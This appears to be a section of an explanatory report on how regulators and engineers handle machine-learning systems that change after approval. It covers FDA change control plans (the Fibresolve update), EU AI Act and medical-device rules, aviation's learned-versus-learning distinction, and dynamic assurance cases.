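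Fibresolve is a rare example with published results. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how its maker, IMVARIA, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the system falls back on version 1. The plan therefore allowed a much bigger change than retraining the same model.

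The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The plan allowed version 2 to be up to ten percentage points worse on either measure, so it passed easily. That margin is generous, because a ten-point fall from 41% sensitivity would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the model used to identify.

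These results are good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but weaker evidence that it helped. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least that favourable to version 2 would occur about 5.5% of the time. IMVARIA, which employs some of the researchers, had also used the same 300 patients to win approval for version 1. Reusing the test set once is a small risk, but a plan with yearly updates would need new patients.

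### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act places its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and models that assess people's creditworthiness. It exempts fraud detection from the creditworthiness category, so the bank's fraud model would not count as high-risk on that ground, but its loan model would.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part. The provider of a credit model can carry out the assessment itself.

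Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3, a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 also contains the EU's equivalent of a change control plan for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

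Suppose the bank's documentation describes monthly retraining of the loan model, with limits on how much its error rates may change. An update within those limits needs no new assessment. An unplanned switch to a faster algorithm might not need one either, if the model still met all the requirements. Using the model to set insurance prices would need a new assessment, because that is a new purpose.

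It is less clear how precise the description has to be. "We will retrain every month and release any model that passes our tests" describes a procedure but gives little information about the resulting changes in performance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Until they appear, a provider would be safer stating the limits on performance as well as the procedure.

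Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any feedback loops that remain. This would apply to a loan model if its predictions of default raised borrowers' interest rates and so caused some of those defaults. The article does not specify a test or an acceptable level of bias, so the provider has to choose and justify its own. For the loan model, the test could involve exempting a random group of borrowers from the model's influence.

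None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start taking effect on August 2, 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on July 27, delayed them. For stand-alone systems such as credit models, the new date is December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products covered by their own safety laws, including medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

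Medical devices also have to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, under which an update can trigger a separate assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers, a lawyer and an employee of the manufacturer Philips, says that the cost of assessment often leads companies to sell devices with models that never change. The European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the regulation in December 2025, and the proposal was still under negotiation in August 2026.

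Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but argue that it won't help with open-ended learning, because a company can include only the changes it anticipates. They have a point, but the retrained alarm shows that a company needs to know in advance only what kind of change it will make and how to tell whether the result is acceptable, not what the new weights will be. A system that acquires new abilities during use is much harder to cover, because a company can't write a test in advance for an ability it doesn't expect.

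A plan also can't control changes made by somebody else. Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that many medical products rely on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may retrain. The product's provider would need a contract that keeps the tested version available, or at least gives the provider time to test the replacement.

### Why aviation separates learned from learning systems

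Aviation regulators distinguish between a model that finishes training before it enters service and one that keeps training in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls the first "learned AI" and the second "learning AI", and treats them as different safety problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that the developer has frozen by the time of approval. The European agency began turning its guidance into formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

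Neither the roadmap nor the concept paper provides a way to approve a model that updates its own weights in flight. A manufacturer can still collect data from flights, retrain the model on the ground and submit a new frozen version for approval. In effect, the pipeline can handle data collection and retraining, but the decision to release an update is made outside it.

This caution makes sense given how safe aircraft have to be. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. Even a thorough test of an updated model therefore supplies only a small part of the evidence. The rest has to come from the design, for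 example from a simpler backup system that takes over when the model fails. The manufacturer also has to explain why all this evidence together is enough.

### Keeping an assurance case up to date

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim, usually that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions that connect them. For the intensive-care alarm, the main claim might be that the device puts patients at no greater risk than ordinary monitoring does. An update affects the supporting claims in different ways.

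| Supporting claim | Evidence | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects emergencies about as well as the original | Test on 600 emergencies | The old result no longer applies, so the team must repeat the test |
| The test patients resemble those in the hospital | Comparison of ages, diagnoses and equipment | None, but the claim can become false without an update if the hospital's patients change |
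| The alarm sounds within two seconds | Timing test on the hospital's hardware | Still valid if the network and software are the same; otherwise the team must repeat it |
| Nurses respond correctly to the alarm | Observation of staff in simulated emergencies | May no longer hold if the alarm sounds in different situations |

To keep the case valid, the manufacturer has to record which model, data and software each piece of evidence depends on. Software can then list the evidence that an update has made obsolete and block the release until somebody replaces that evidence. Collecting all the evidence again would be safer but slow, while repeating only the accuracy test would miss a change in how nurses respond.

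Denney, Pai and Habli proposed a method for continuously updating the argument that a system is safe in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). Engineers first identify the most uncertain parts of the argument and attach measurements to them. Software monitors those measurements while the system is in use and analyses what a change means for the argument. Rules written in advance then determine the response, such as removing a part of the argument whose assumption has failed or asking an engineer to review a piece of evidence.

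In the alarm example, one measurement could be the share of patients with pacemakers. Suppose they made up 5% of the test patients, and a hospital opens a heart unit that raises their share of its patients to 30%. A rule could then withdraw the claim that the test patients resemble the hospital's, stop further updates there and call for the manufacturer to run a separate test on pacemaker patients. The rule could take effect before anybody retrained the model and without waiting for doctors to label new emergencies.

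The proposal was a short paper that described an approach without testing in a trial whether it made systems safer. Its rules can respond only to changes that somebody thought to measure, and measurements that depend on knowing the correct answers, such as the number of missed emergencies, still arrive late. An automatically updated case can also look complete when its reasoning has failed. For example, a retrained alarm could pass its sensitivity test and have every required document present and current, yet fail in ways that nurses who had learned the old model's weak spots don't expect. Software can check that the evidence is up to date, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the claim.
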